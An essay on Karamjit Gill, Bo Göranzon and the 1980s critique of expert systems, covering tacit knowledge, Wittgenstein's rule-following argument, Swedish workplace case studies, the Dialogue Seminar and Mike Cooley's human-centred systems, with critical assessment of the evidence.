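# Karamjit S. Gill on tacit knowledge, skill and the limits of formalisation in AI

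## Karamjit Gill, Bo Göranzon and the expert systems of the 1980s

Karamjit S. Gill is professor emeritus at the University of Brighton and the founding editor of *AI & Society*, a journal about artificial intelligence and its effects on social life. Since the 1980s Gill has argued that nobody can fully write down practical knowledge and judgement as rules, and that no machine can compute them from data. People acquire both by doing the work, usually alongside others who already do it well. Gill thinks computers should support human skill, and objects when designers treat them as a substitute.

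Karamjit Gill's argument took shape in the heyday of expert systems, programs that were supposed to contain a specialist's knowledge. In Stockholm, Bo Göranzon, who led a research programme on computers and occupational skill, was reaching similar conclusions from workplace studies and the philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Swedish authors had their own reasons, so Gill did not necessarily share their claims. Satinder P. Gill is a different scholar, who researches communication and is managing editor of the same journal, according to the University of Cambridge's *Satinder Gill* page.

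### Building an expert system

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules and facts, usually gathered from human experts. The builder, known as a knowledge engineer, began by asking someone good at the job how they decided particular cases, then turned the answers into if-then rules. This step is formalisation, which means expressing knowledge as explicit symbols, rules or procedures that a machine can process.

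The engineer put the rules in one part of the program. A separate part, the inference engine, compared each rule's conditions with the facts of the case. If the conditions held, it added the rule's conclusion to the facts, and it repeated the process until no rule could add anything new. Some systems instead worked backwards from a suspected conclusion to the facts that would support it. Either way, the engineer could correct one rule without rewriting the whole program, and the program could list the rules behind its advice.

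Here is an invented example. A knowledge engineer interviews a surveyor who finds the causes of damp in old houses. The surveyor looks for a salty tide mark low on the wall and feels the plaster. If the mark is there and the plaster is wet, she says, water is coming up from the ground, and if the house has no damp-proof course (a waterproof layer near the foot of the wall), that is why. The engineer writes three rules:

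1. IF there is a tide mark below 1.2 metres AND the moisture meter reads above 20, THEN ground water is rising in the wall.
2. IF ground water is rising in the wall AND the house has no damp-proof course, THEN the missing damp-proof course is the cause.
3. IF the missing damp-proof course is the cause, THEN recommend installing one.

A user enters a tide mark at 0.9 metres, a meter reading of 24 and no damp-proof course. Rule 1 yields the conclusion "rising ground water". Once that conclusion is added to the facts, rule 2 yields the cause and rule 3 the recommendation.

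Know-how can be lost between the interview and the writing of the first rule. The surveyor said that she felt the plaster. When the engineer asked how wet counts as wet, she could only answer that you get to know it, so the engineer substituted a meter reading for her touch. The two agree in most houses, but salts in old plaster can make a meter read high when the wall is dry. In such a house, the program will recommend an expensive repair that the surveyor would not. The chain of rules is still valid, and a user cannot tell from the rules that anything is missing.

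A builder of expert systems can respond by adding a rule about salts, and the surveyor may well be able to state that rule once someone shows her the mistake. So the disagreement is about whether such repairs ever end. Richard Ennals, who had worked in Alvey, the British government's programme for advanced computing, later drew a useful distinction in his introduction to *Dialogue, Skill and Tacit Knowledge* (Göranzon, Hammarén and Ennals, 2006). He separates the facts and rules that experts can state from implicit knowledge, such as accepted procedures that interviewers can draw out with ordinary methods. He puts tacit knowledge, which those methods do not reliably reach, below both. The rule about salts would be implicit knowledge, while the feel of wet plaster, if Ennals is right, would be tacit.

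Göranzon's own chapter in that collection describes the case of Per Svensson, who was responsible for developing a computer system that Sweden's Agricultural Administration used to value forests. The system checked incoming data by fixed rules and reported errors, but the data varied too much for the rules to catch every error. Experienced users found the remaining errors at a speed that new employees could not understand, and when asked how, they said they saw it was an error. An attempt to document the skill produced a huge catalogue of possible errors and remedies. Newcomers found it frightening and of little use, and the experienced users worked faster and more surely without it.

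This is one practitioner's report, and it includes no measurements. The catalogue was written for people, so the report doesn't show how well a program would have done with it. But it does show that a serious attempt to write down a skill failed in an ordinary office, even though the people involved wanted it to work.

### Tacit knowledge and the "bottleneck"

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is a familiar face, which most people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. They rely on the features while attending to the face. Satinder P. Gill (2023), in *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures*, explains that for Polanyi such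 levels of awareness together make up a single act of knowing, which is personal and bodily. This suggests why an engineer's interview with an expert might fail even when the expert is willing and articulate. The engineer asks the expert to attend to particulars that the expert relies on, but does not attend to, while working.

The builders saw this mainly as a production problem. A program could be no better than its rules. They could reuse the inference engine for another subject, but someone had to get each new rule from an expert who had little time and often could not state it. They called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

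Satinder Gill describes a zealous mission in the 1980s and 1990s to extract tacit knowledge from experts' heads and turn it into data, and objects that the builders of expert systems came to see a valuable quality as an obstruction. *A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, attributes to the knowledge engineers the larger ambition of capturing particular experts' knowledge in one perfect explicit language, after which organisations could do without many expensive experts and teachers.

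Both accounts come from opponents looking back over decades, and the builders deserve a kinder reading than these accounts give them. "Bottleneck" is a fair name for the stage where a project loses most of its time, and an engineer can use it without believing that all of a skill can be extracted. A program that handles the ordinary cases may still be worth having. But the critics have a point that the word implies the knowledge can be extracted. It can lead engineers to look for a faster method without considering that some of the knowledge may be impossible to extract by any method.

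### From Brighton to MIT and back

Gill came to the subject through education and the arts. In 1981 he started the Computer-Aided Animated Arts Theatre, a project at Brighton to design interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. The project led to the SEAKE Centre, a research centre on the social and educational uses of knowledge engineering. In the summer of 1981 he also came across *Architect or Bee?* by the engineer Mike Cooley. Cooley was the architect of the 1976 Lucas Workers' Plan, which called for socially useful technology and for work that drew on people's skills. The plan became a foundation of human-centred systems, a European tradition of designing technology to support human skill instead of replacing it.

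Gill (2016) recounts what followed in *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial named after Cooley's book. In 1983 the SEAKE Centre held a conference called Artificial Intelligence for Society, chaired by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Gill edited a volume of the same title from its proceedings, which Wiley published in 1986. In between, he spent a sabbatical year with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public body that supported technology networks linking universities, trade unions and community groups. Cooley sponsored a research visit to the United States.

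Gill met Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, had set judgement against calculation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and Gill adopted the contrast. In *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) credits Weizenbaum with inspiring the journal and recalls walking with him to the MIT Media Lab to meet Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The plan for the journal came out of a seminar Gill gave there. Weizenbaum and Minsky both supported it, although the journal set out to question Minsky's own field. Its working title was *Knowledge and Society*. Jamie Cameron, who had just moved from Wiley to open Springer's London office, proposed *AI & Society*, and Cooley supplied the subtitle, *Journal of human-centred systems*.

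Nearly all of this account rests on Gill's own recollections, published some thirty years later in the journal he edits, and his dates are inconsistent. In the 2016 editorial, he writes that Springer launched the journal in July 1986. In a second editorial of that year, *Transformative engagement*, Gill (2016) dates the founding to July 1986 and the launch to 1987, at a workshop on computers and social responsibility in Seattle. The first volume is dated 1987, which fits the second version. Gill also presents the conference and the journal as a reply to politicians who held that there was no such thing as society. Margaret Thatcher's famous remark to that effect was not printed until the autumn of 1987, so it cannot have prompted either, though the political mood may have.

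### Göranzon's programme in Stockholm

The Swedish research was older and started closer to everyday work. From 1977 to 1989 Göranzon led Education–Work–Technology, a project at the Swedish Center for Working Life (Arbetslivscentrum) on what happens to an occupation's skill after years of computer use. *Det praktiska intellektet* (Molander, 1992), a philosopher's close reading of Göranzon's doctoral thesis of the same name, lists its main case studies as heating and ventilation designers, social insurance offices, and foresters who valued standing timber.

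Most of the programs in these studies calculated or kept records and were not expert systems, so the Swedish evidence concerns computerisation in general, and applying it to expert systems required a further argument. Trade unions were involved early. In August 1979 Göranzon addressed the congress of the insurance employees' union on protecting occupational knowledge when computers support the handling of cases. The speech is an appendix to the project's first collected account, *Datautvecklingens filosofi* ("The philosophy of computer development: Tacit knowledge and new technology"), by Göranzon, Furth and colleagues (1983). The book also includes an exchange between Göranzon and an opponent, the computer scientist Erik Sandewall, under the heading "Can knowledge be stored in a machine?" One of Göranzon's replies is titled "Epistemological mistake".

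The project brought the phrase "tacit knowledge" into Swedish debate, perhaps too successfully. Molander compares the phrase to flypaper because it caught much more than it was meant to. By 1988 Göranzon was writing that the concept needed a cleansing bath, and Molander thought that overuse had made it useless. This broad use also makes the thesis hard to test, because people call knowledge "tacit" both when nobody has yet written it down and when nobody could. Only the second kind permanently limits a rule-based program.

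In May and June 1988 the Center held a conference in Stockholm on Culture, Language and Artificial Intelligence. Göranzon and Florin (1992) report in *Skill and Education* that it drew more than 300 researchers and practitioners from technology, philosophy, literature, linguistics and other fields, and that it grew out of a project on AI and the professions within COST 13, a European Commission research programme. Göranzon adds in *The Practical Intellect* that the participants came from over 15 countries. They included Gill, Cooley, Ennals and Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher and critic of AI. Dreyfus asked in a talk whether Socrates was to blame for the idea that thinking is rule-based computation, and *AI & Society* printed a paper by him on that theme the same year.

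Springer published six books from this circle:

- *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), editors Göranzon and Ingela Josefson
- *Artificial Intelligence, Culture and Language* (1990), editors Göranzon and Magnus Florin
- *Dialogue and Technology* (1991), editors Göranzon and Florin
- *Skill and Education* (1992), editors Göranzon and Florin
- *The Practical Intellect* (1992), by Göranzon
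- *Skill, Technology and Enlightenment* (1995), editor Göranzon

The first came out on 30 May 1988, too early to include the conference's results. Most contributors to the three volumes with Florin were conference participants. Göranzon and Florin (1991) acknowledge in *Dialogue and Technology* that some of the writing also owes its philosophical and literary bent to the Dialogue Seminar at the Royal Dramatic Theatre in Stockholm.

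### What linked Gill and Göranzon

Gill traces the connection to a visit that Göranzon and Josefson made to Brighton. He recalls that they came because both the journal and the 1986 book had taken up the tacit dimension of knowledge, and that they were then planning the Stockholm conference. However, *Transformative engagement* lists Göranzon among the journal's founders in July 1986, which would put the first contact earlier.

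Gill and Göranzon published each other's work. Göranzon's paper "The Practice of the Use of Computers", which distinguishes three kinds of knowledge and draws on Wittgenstein's account of rule-following, appeared in the first volume of Gill's journal, *AI & Society*, in 1987. It appeared again as a chapter, Göranzon (1988), in Göranzon and Josefson (1988), *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, which also includes Gill's chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Social Action: Education and Training". The journal later published Göranzon, Florin and Sällström (1988), *The concept of dialogue*, and Granström and Göranzon (2012), *Turing's man*.

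At least three of the six Springer books belong to a series called *Artificial intelligence and society*. Gill says he edited a Springer series on human-centred systems, which may be the same series described more loosely. Gill's 2019 editorial misprints Göranzon's name as "Bo Corazon (Stockholm)" when listing him as leader of the European research network on language, culture and AI. The name is correct, apart from the dots on the o, about a page later.

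Gill and Göranzon co-wrote none of these works. Göranzon had put tacit knowledge in a subtitle by 1983, and according to Gill, his own work on tacit knowledge brought the Swedes to Brighton. If that is right, the two lines of research began separately.

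## The Swedish case that skill cannot be reduced to rules

### Three kinds of knowledge

Designers of knowledge-based systems must decide what counts as knowledge, and Göranzon thought that participants in the 1980s debate overrated theory and overlooked other kinds of knowledge. In "The Practice of the Use of Computers", his 1987 paper in *AI & Society*, he distinguished three kinds. Propositional knowledge is what a profession has put into theories, methods and regulations, which a newcomer can study from books. Practical knowledge comes from doing the work. Knowledge of familiarity comes from examining the examples that others in the same practice hand on.

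A student nurse who learns the symptoms of senile dementia from a handbook has propositional knowledge. A year on the ward gives her practical knowledge. If she has also listened to older colleagues discuss patients who did not fit the handbook, she has begun to acquire familiarity.

*The Nurse As An Engineer* (Josefson, 2008, a reprint of her 1988 chapter) credits the Norwegian philosopher Kjell S. Johannessen with coining "propositional knowledge" and "knowledge of familiarity". English-speaking philosophers already used the first term, so he coined only the second, which is *förtrogenhetskunskap* in Swedish and has no settled English equivalent.

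Göranzon mainly claims that the first kind depends on the other two. People interpret a regulation through the skill and familiarity they have gained at work. If an organisation gets rid of those, he argues, the regulation loses its meaning too, because nobody left knows how to apply it. The information a computer stores and prints out is raw material for a qualified person to interpret. He overreaches when he adds that without such interpretation an activity moves towards chaos and death "according to the second law of thermodynamics". That law concerns heat and entropy and doesn't apply to the work of an insurance office. His better reason for the dependence comes from Wittgenstein.

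### Why rules run out

Johannessen gives the fullest version of the argument in a chapter of the 2006 collection by Göranzon and colleagues. He starts from the logical positivists, philosophers of the early twentieth century who hoped to state all scientific knowledge in one exact language. They tied each word to the world with a rule of this form:

T applies if and only if P1 and P2 and … and Pn are all present.

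T is the word and the Ps are properties that anyone can observe. The conditions in an expert system's rules look much the same. But how does a person know how to apply such a rule?

In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a pupil is learning to continue a series by adding two. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to go on in the same way. The pupil thinks he has, because he took the instruction to mean "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on". Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his reading and the teacher's. The teacher can explain the instruction with another rule, but the pupil may take that one in an unexpected way too.

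The general argument runs as follows:

1. People can apply any rule in more than one way, and its wording does not settle which way is right.
2. If an interpretation is to settle it, someone has to put the interpretation into words, which makes it another rule.
3. By step 1, people can apply that rule in more than one way too.
4. So if understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, nobody would ever get as far as applying one.
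5. People do apply rules, usually correctly and without hesitation.
6. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and people show it in what they do.

Wittgenstein calls this a practice. In *On Certainty* he writes: "Our rules leave loop-holes open, and the practice has to speak for itself." A learner picks up a practice from examples and from other people's corrections, until he responds to new cases as they do. Examples can be misunderstood just as rules can, since the pupil had 500 of them and still went wrong. They work because people mostly react to them in the same way, just as nearly everyone looks where a finger is pointing.

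Johannessen calls what the learner acquires "intransitive understanding". He takes the term from Wittgenstein's remarks on melodies and pictures, which a person can understand without being able to put that understanding into other terms. He argues that such understanding is tacit for a logical reason, because someone would still have to know how to apply even a fuller description. This gives a strict meaning to "tacit knowledge", a phrase that Molander complained had come to cover almost anything.

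His own illustration is from art history. Nobody can list the necessary and sufficient conditions for calling a painting mannerist. A student learns the style by looking at agreed examples while an expert comments on them. Suppose a museum then shows her an unknown Italian picture of the right period that resembles the examples in some respects but not others, and she has to judge whether it is mannerist. If other art historians accept her verdict, the picture becomes one of the examples they use to judge the next one.

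Johannessen, drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, thinks that physics works like this too. Students learn Newton's second law as *f = ma*, but they have to rewrite it for each sort of problem. For a falling body it becomes *mg = m(d²s/dt²)*, where *s* is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length *l* at angle θ, it becomes *mg* sin θ = −*ml*(d²θ/dt²). Students learn to see which form fits by working through model problems. Göranzon quotes Kuhn's view that something goes wrong when people replace such examples with rules extracted from them.

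The American philosopher Allan Janik extended the argument to disputes about technology. At "Is the computer a tool?", a 1979 conference in Sigtuna, Sweden, he spoke about essentially contested concepts, over which people disagree so deeply that they cannot even agree what their dispute is about, and no definition will end it. Göranzon concluded that the way people picture the relation between man and machine decides what they ask about computers. Janik (1988) later asked in *Tacit Knowledge, Working Life and Scientific Method* what tacit knowledge implies for expert systems at work, and what philosophers of science could learn from studies of working life. In asking the second question, he treated the workplace as a source of evidence about knowledge, as the Swedish project did.

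### What the argument proves

If the argument is sound, no list of rules is complete by itself. Whoever uses the list must already know how to apply it, and adding rules will not supply that knowledge. Göranzon also maintains that it is logically impossible for one person alone to follow a rule. Wittgenstein's readers still dispute this, but the point about lists doesn't depend on it.

The argument does not prove that a machine could never do the task. It holds for every rule, including the rules of addition, yet a pocket calculator can add. The calculator's circuits pass from one state to the next without interpreting an instruction, so the regress never begins. The sum is right even if, as a follower of Wittgenstein may argue, only the people who built the calculator and rely on it are really following a rule. Showing that a program cannot value a forest or nurse a patient therefore requires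 a further premise about forests or patients.

Göranzon distinguishes two sorts of activity. In a routine practice the rules are closed, meaning that they describe the activity completely, and he accepts that such rules suit a computer. In a development practice the rules are open, meaning that their wording allows several interpretations, and people keep working out what they require. The distinction is useful, but he gives no test for it. His argument also implies that even closed rules rest on a practice, so "closed" can only mean that practitioners agree on how to apply the rules so reliably that nobody needs to ask. Finding out whether that is true of a particular job requires looking at the job.

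### Judging light in photography

Göranzon's most detailed example is a text by the photographer Peter Gullers, which the 1987 paper quotes at length. Gullers begins with an advertisement for a camera that people can use without any knowledge of photography. The manufacturer has built in a program that makes all the important decisions. If there is too little light, the camera blocks the exposure or fires a flash. The user cannot change the program or see how it reaches its settings. He discovers that a picture is too dark only after developing it, and then has trouble working out why.

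A simple automatic camera of this kind works from a formula:

*N²/t = LS/K*

*N* describes the size of the lens opening (a larger *N* means a smaller opening), *t* is the time the shutter stays open, *L* is the average brightness of the scene, *S* is the sensitivity of the film and *K* is a constant that the manufacturer chooses. The camera measures *L* and sets *N* and *t* accordingly.

Gullers describes a rolling mill where glowing steel lights up a sooty building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dark interior has a brightness of 10 units and fills nine-tenths of the frame, while a glowing billet has a brightness of 1,000 and fills the rest. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. A camera set for that average will let in about an eleventh of the light the interior needs, and the workers will come out black.

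A photographer who wants to show the workers exposes for the interior and lets the billet burn out to white. One who wants to show the surface of the steel exposes for the steel instead, giving the film even less light than the camera would. The formula is correct in both cases, but it doesn't specify which brightness to use for *L*. That depends on what the picture is for.

Gullers describes what he perceives and remembers when setting an exposure, and mentions no calculation. He notices whether it is summer or winter, morning or evening, and whether the sun is breaking through cloud. In the mill he sees how light from the sloping skylights contrasts with the dirty air, and he feels the floor shake under the camera. He remembers similar scenes, the mistakes he made in them, and the hours he spent correcting those mistakes in the darkroom. Then his thumb and index finger turn the exposure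 knob to a setting that "feels right".

These memories are what Göranzon calls familiarity, but they blur his distinction between familiarity and practical knowledge. He defines familiarity as what a person learns from other people's examples, and practical knowledge as what a person learns from their own experience, yet Gullers draws almost entirely on his own experience. It seems safer to treat familiarity as acquaintance with many cases, however a person learned of them.

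The manufacturer could add a rule to ignore small, very bright areas, but this would spoil the picture of the billet while saving the picture of the workers. Better automatic exposure was still possible. Nikon's FA, which went on sale in 1983, measured five parts of the frame separately and chose an exposure from the pattern. Such a camera gets most ordinary pictures right without any information about what the photographer wants. The example is therefore good evidence that expert judgement does not consist in applying the formula, but much weaker evidence that a machine cannot match the results.

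Gullers also complains that anyone who relies on the automatic meter for years tends to lose the ability to judge light and becomes less sensitive to its shades. He says skill in composition and printing declines too. The worst effect, for him, is that the program cuts him off from his memories, because he no longer does the work that used to call them up. This may well be true, and would be even if every exposure were perfect.

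### The boat-builder, the forecasters and the nurses

Göranzon's other craftsman is Gösta, a boat-builder on Sweden's west coast. The carpenter Thomas Tempte, who also attended the Sigtuna conference, described how Gösta taught by doing the job in front of the learner and adding a few words, often a story about a craftsman who had done it differently and got it wrong. If someone asked him a question, he paused, then answered very precisely. Tempte thought Gösta said so little because people in his trade had never developed a tradition of explaining their work in words.

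Göranzon praises Tempte's description but rejects his explanation. He thinks Tempte assumed that words could express everything, whereas a teacher can do no more than show and comment. The story doesn't settle this, and Gösta's precise answers slightly favour Tempte. Göranzon takes his conclusion from Wittgenstein and reads it into the boatyard story.

Maja-Lisa Perby studied how meteorologists made short-term local forecasts, and what happened to their knowledge when computer-generated weather maps were introduced as an aid. She found that forecasters relied on what she called an inner weather picture, a sense of the whole situation that they built up by working through maps and observations. If so, a finished map may save time but also remove some of the work through which they came to understand the weather.

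Ingela Josefson wrote about nurses when their training was moving from teaching hospitals to universities and designers were planning expert systems for them. Hodges' Model's *'Nurse as Engineer' by Josefson* (2025), a nursing blog post, quotes passages from her 1988 chapter, which draws on the nursing theorists Katie Eriksson and Judy Ozbolt and describes several models of the nurse. In the engineering model, the nurse collects data, makes a diagnosis, sets objectives, chooses from a known repertoire of treatments and checks the result. An expert system could support each step. In the research model, too, every patient is unique, but nobody can analyse how the nurse searches for an answer, because she relies more on judgement and intuition.

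Josefson worried about patients who do not match the handbook. She wrote that a new nurse faced with such a patient is likely to cling to the rules regardless of what she sees. This is plausible, but the chapter draws largely on theories of nursing, so it is more useful as an account of what was at stake than as evidence of how nurses perform.

Büssing and Ewert tested nurses more directly. They worked with nursing experts to design a critical situation, presented it to 16 experienced nurses in a laboratory, and developed a method for making the nurses' tacit knowledge explicit. They point out that people pick up such knowledge at work without reflecting on it, so it can contain errors. They also note that some studies find experts superior and others find them no better than laypeople. The Swedish authors say much less about the possibility that a confident practitioner is wrong.

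### How far to trust the case studies

Adrian Ratkic, who took part in the later research in Stockholm, explains in the collection by Göranzon and colleagues that questionnaires and planned interviews rarely reach the core of a professional's skill. Göranzon and Perby therefore worked with few people and held conversations that could go on for years, so that the right questions emerged gradually.

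One weakness of this method is that, over several years, the researcher also teaches the practitioner how to talk about the work. Ratkic relates the approach to action research, in which researchers try to improve a practice while they study it. The Swedish researchers also had a theory of tacit knowledge and tended to choose reflective practitioners who could write about their own experience. Another team could not easily repeat such a study to check the result.

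The tradition covered very different occupations. Alsterdal (2002), in *Hertig av ovisshet* ("Duke of Uncertainty"), lists process operators in paper and chemical plants, systems engineers, doctors and nurses among the groups already studied. In her own three case studies, two in Denmark and Norway, she studied assistant nurses, who have little formal training and long experience. She found that they had knowledge of familiarity, and a feel for the rhythm of the work that she also recognised in the earlier studies of highly educated groups. This supports Göranzon's complaint that people too easily assume that someone without theoretical knowledge of a field knows nothing about it. However, Alsterdal had trained in the programme whose theory she applied, so her studies are not an independent test.

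Studies like these can show that a job requires a skill its official description leaves out. One good case is enough to show this, and the Swedish researchers had several. The studies are weaker evidence that computers destroy skill. By 1983 Göranzon had reported that people's ability to make reliable judgements had worn away after four or five years of computer use. To establish that, someone would have to test the same people before and after those years, or compare them with similar people who had no computers.

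The studies also cannot show that rules would do the job worse. Beginning with Paul Meehl in the 1950s, American psychologists found that simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes at least as well as experienced clinicians. A formula may match an expert's results without describing how the expert reaches them.

### Apprenticeship and the Dialogue Seminar

If people learn a practice through examples and correction, they need somewhere to get both. In *Automation — Skill — Apprenticeship*, Gullers (1988) argues that firms should keep apprenticeship because modern production no longer gives learners room to develop skill. He thinks the automated factory rests on a belief that a formal language can describe all human thought and action, and he says that every attempt to build such a factory had so far refuted this belief. Workers who train on formulas at the expense of practice lose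 an enormous amount of "association material", the same phrase he used for his memories of light. He wants firms to limit formalisation so that workers keep a feel for things.

Göranzon added that examples have to come from the practice itself. Finding faults in aeroplanes will not teach anyone to find errors in forest data, so he doubted that general computer skills could replace knowledge of an occupation. He also thought finding a good example takes a special talent.

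The Dialogue Seminar method applies this idea to people who are already experienced. Göranzon founded the seminar in 1985, with the writer Magnus Florin and the physicist Pehr Sällström, as a forum at the Royal Dramatic Theatre. He later developed the method with Maria Hammarén, a journalist turned researcher, and Combitech Systems, a Swedish engineering company. Hammarén outlined it in her 1999 doctoral dissertation.

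Ratkic describes how it worked in a course for doctoral students at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The group met three times in one autumn, for two full days each time. Before each meeting, participants read a set text slowly "with pen in hand", noted what it brought to mind from their own work, and turned the notes into two or three pages. At the meeting, each participant read their pages aloud and the others commented, while a leader kept the discussion on course. One member wrote "minutes of ideas", a record of the main themes, which the group returned to at the next meeting.

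The seminar uses set texts, which might be by Montaigne, Descartes or Diderot, because asking people directly about their skill works badly. A manager who cannot explain how she handles a failing project may recognise something of it in an old book, and then find that she has a story to tell. Participants do not have to define their skill. Ratkic compares the knowledge engineer, by contrast, to Socrates, who pressed the prophet Euthyphro for a definition of piety.

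The movement holds that words cannot capture skill, yet it asks practitioners to write. Hammarén wants people to "write what you didn't know you knew". They write examples that other practitioners can compare with their own, and nobody expects a beginner to do the job from the text alone. Much of what they write must be knowledge they could have stated earlier if someone had asked the right questions. Writing it down is valuable to a company, but it does not test Johannessen's claim that some knowledge cannot be put into words.

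Ennals writes that the method has transformed the cultures of some organisations. The chief executive of Combitech and several of its managers wrote chapters about their experience, so the evidence comes mainly from people who had chosen the method and invested in it. The method would be hard to copy from a description. Ratkic warns against superficial use and compares a seminar leader to a theatre director, who has to learn the job under more experienced people.

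## Gill's critique of knowledge-based systems, 1986 to 1996

The Swedish researchers tried to protect skill mainly by changing how people learn and talk about their work, but Karamjit Gill also wanted to change the machines. In *Artificial Intelligence for Society* (1986), Gill and his contributors complained that developers were neglecting the problems of technological society, and they asked whether human knowledge and human needs are the same everywhere. His own chapter dealt with knowledge transfer, or how one person's knowledge reaches another. His chapters in the Stockholm volumes covered education and training (1988) and cultures, languages and mediation (1990). Two 1996 essays combined these interests into a programme for design.

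"Gill 1988" could refer to a work by either Karamjit Gill or Satinder Gill. The bibliographies of both 1996 essays list Satinder Gill's 1988 paper, "On Two AI Traditions", but omit Karamjit Gill's own chapter from that year.

### From expert to machine to user

Gill explains why knowledge changes on the way in *Knowledge Networking in Cross Cultural Settings*, a paper from about 2000 that quotes heavily from his work of 1996. Applied to an expert system, his argument runs like this:

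1. People produce knowledge together, and part of it is tacit because it consists of personal experience.
2. The tacit part depends on the social and cultural setting in which people acquired it.
3. A knowledge engineer can pass on only what somebody has put into a public, codified form.
4. Even that part may mean little to a user in another setting, unless somebody recreates a suitable context.
5. So the user does not receive what the expert knew.

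He concludes that knowledge "cannot be codified and explicated as if it were data".

The damp surveyor's program shows both losses. First, it lacks her feel for wet plaster. Second, when it recommends a damp-proof course to a young builder who has never seen salts cause a false reading on a damp meter, he lacks her sense of when to doubt that advice. A better interview might repair the first loss, but the second would remain because it depends on the builder.

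Gill's evidence is that even academics, whose knowledge is public and written down, rely on lectures, seminars and workshops to pass it on. This is suggestive, although people also go to seminars for company and the discipline of a timetable. He weakens his case by contrasting knowledge with technology, whose transfer he calls explicit and linear. The sociologist Harry Collins had reported in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had managed to build a new type of laser from written instructions alone. The builders needed contact with people who had already made one work. Collins's result undermines Gill's contrast but supports his main point, since it shows that transferring technology can also depend on tacit knowledge.

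Gill writes that tacit knowledge reflects struggles for power in the society it comes from and can reinforce local beliefs. If so, preserving it is not always good, and somebody has to decide whose tacit knowledge deserves support.

### One best way, one science, one language

In 1996, Gill edited a book on human-machine symbiosis. In its opening chapter, he blamed a "mechanistic" view of science for society's growing dependence on technology and for the brittleness of its institutions.

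The "one best way" comes from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. Taylor wanted managers to find the quickest method for each job and to tell workers exactly how to follow it. An expert system that gives a single recommendation treats a diagnosis in much the same way.

Gill uses the phrase "sameness of science" for the belief that there is only one kind of science and technology, whatever the culture. Mike Cooley had made a similar complaint in *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987), published in the first volume of *AI & Society*. He asked why cultures that produce different music and literature should not produce different technologies too. This is a good question about technology, since engineers choose what to build and for whom. It has less force against science, because an electric current obeys the same law in every culture.

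The "dream of the exact language" is the hope of stating everything people know in symbols that leave no room for interpretation. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had used nearly the same words for a chapter title in one of the Stockholm volumes. Stapleton, Smith and Murphy (2004), in *Systems engineering methodologies, tacit knowledge and communities of practice*, trace the hope to Leibniz, who tried to devise such a language in the seventeenth century. They think it survives among systems engineers who treat knowledge as a complicated set of data.

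Only this last complaint rests on the Swedish argument about rules. Engineers could give up the idea of one best way and still write everything in an exact language, for instance by programming a computer to list five treatments instead of one. Gill wanted the human-centred tradition to "moderate" science and technology by bringing in purpose, diversity and participation, but he did not ask engineers to abandon formal methods.

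Gill also held that the pursuit of technical efficiency makes systems brittle. Moore (1996) gives an example in *Human-Centred Design*, a magazine article that quotes Gill's definition of the tradition. Moore had drawn cash in Spain, forgotten about an automatic payment and gone overdrawn. A bank clerk who knew the account might have noticed the foreign withdrawals, remembered that the university would pay its staff in two days, and held the payment. But a bank could easily write a rule for that, so the example shows that the designers left something out, not that it was impossible to include.

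### Deskilling and the Lucas Plan

Gill's alternative came largely from Cooley, an Irish-born engineer and trade union leader who worked at Lucas Aerospace. In the 1970s, when the company's workers expected redundancies, their shop stewards drew up a plan for about 150 products that the workers could make with their existing skills. One proposal was for remote-controlled machines that would reproduce a skilled operator's movements in dangerous places such as mines. Management rejected the plan. Lowry (2020) emphasises how a group of fairly conventional, mostly middle-aged trade unionists organised to pool what they knew.

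Cooley feared that computers would do to designers what Taylor had done to machinists. Taylor moved the thinking part of a job from the workshop to the office, which at first made office work more interesting. Cooley argued that once firms had expensive computers in the office, they would divide up and time the work there too. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, had already written that the division of labour works on mental tasks.

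Cooley's main example is HARNESS, a software package for architects. It treated a building as a communication route, and the architect arranged ready-made elements around that route on a screen but could not change them. At a meeting of the British Computer Society, local authority architects reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skill. This harmed those architects, but the employers' opinion does not show that they had lost their skill.

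Some of Cooley's other evidence is poor. He cites experiments published in 1973 in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second. If that had been true of screens in general, design offices could not have kept using them.

### Human-machine symbiosis

Gill and Cooley both proposed human-machine symbiosis as the remedy, with the person and the machine each contributing what the other lacks. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had written of "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Gill describes Cooley's version as a collaboration between human judgement and the machine's capacity to calculate, which matches the contrast Gill took from Weizenbaum. He also speaks more broadly of a symbiosis between tacit and objective knowledge.

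This gave Gill a design programme, which the Swedish argument lacked. If people cannot put all their skill into rules, designers should build machines that let them use it. In his 1996 essays he presented symbiosis and socially useful technology as the two cornerstones of the British tradition, and linked that tradition to Scandinavian workplace democracy and the German programme to humanise work.

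However, Cooley himself warned that the idea could lead designers to give the routine parts of a job to the computer and the creative parts to a person, dividing the work just as Taylor would have done. Nobody can say in advance when the creative part will be needed, because that depends on what happens in the routine part. Yet Cooley elsewhere defined symbiosis as leaving qualitative judgements to the person and quantitative elements to the machine, which seems very similar to the split he warned against.

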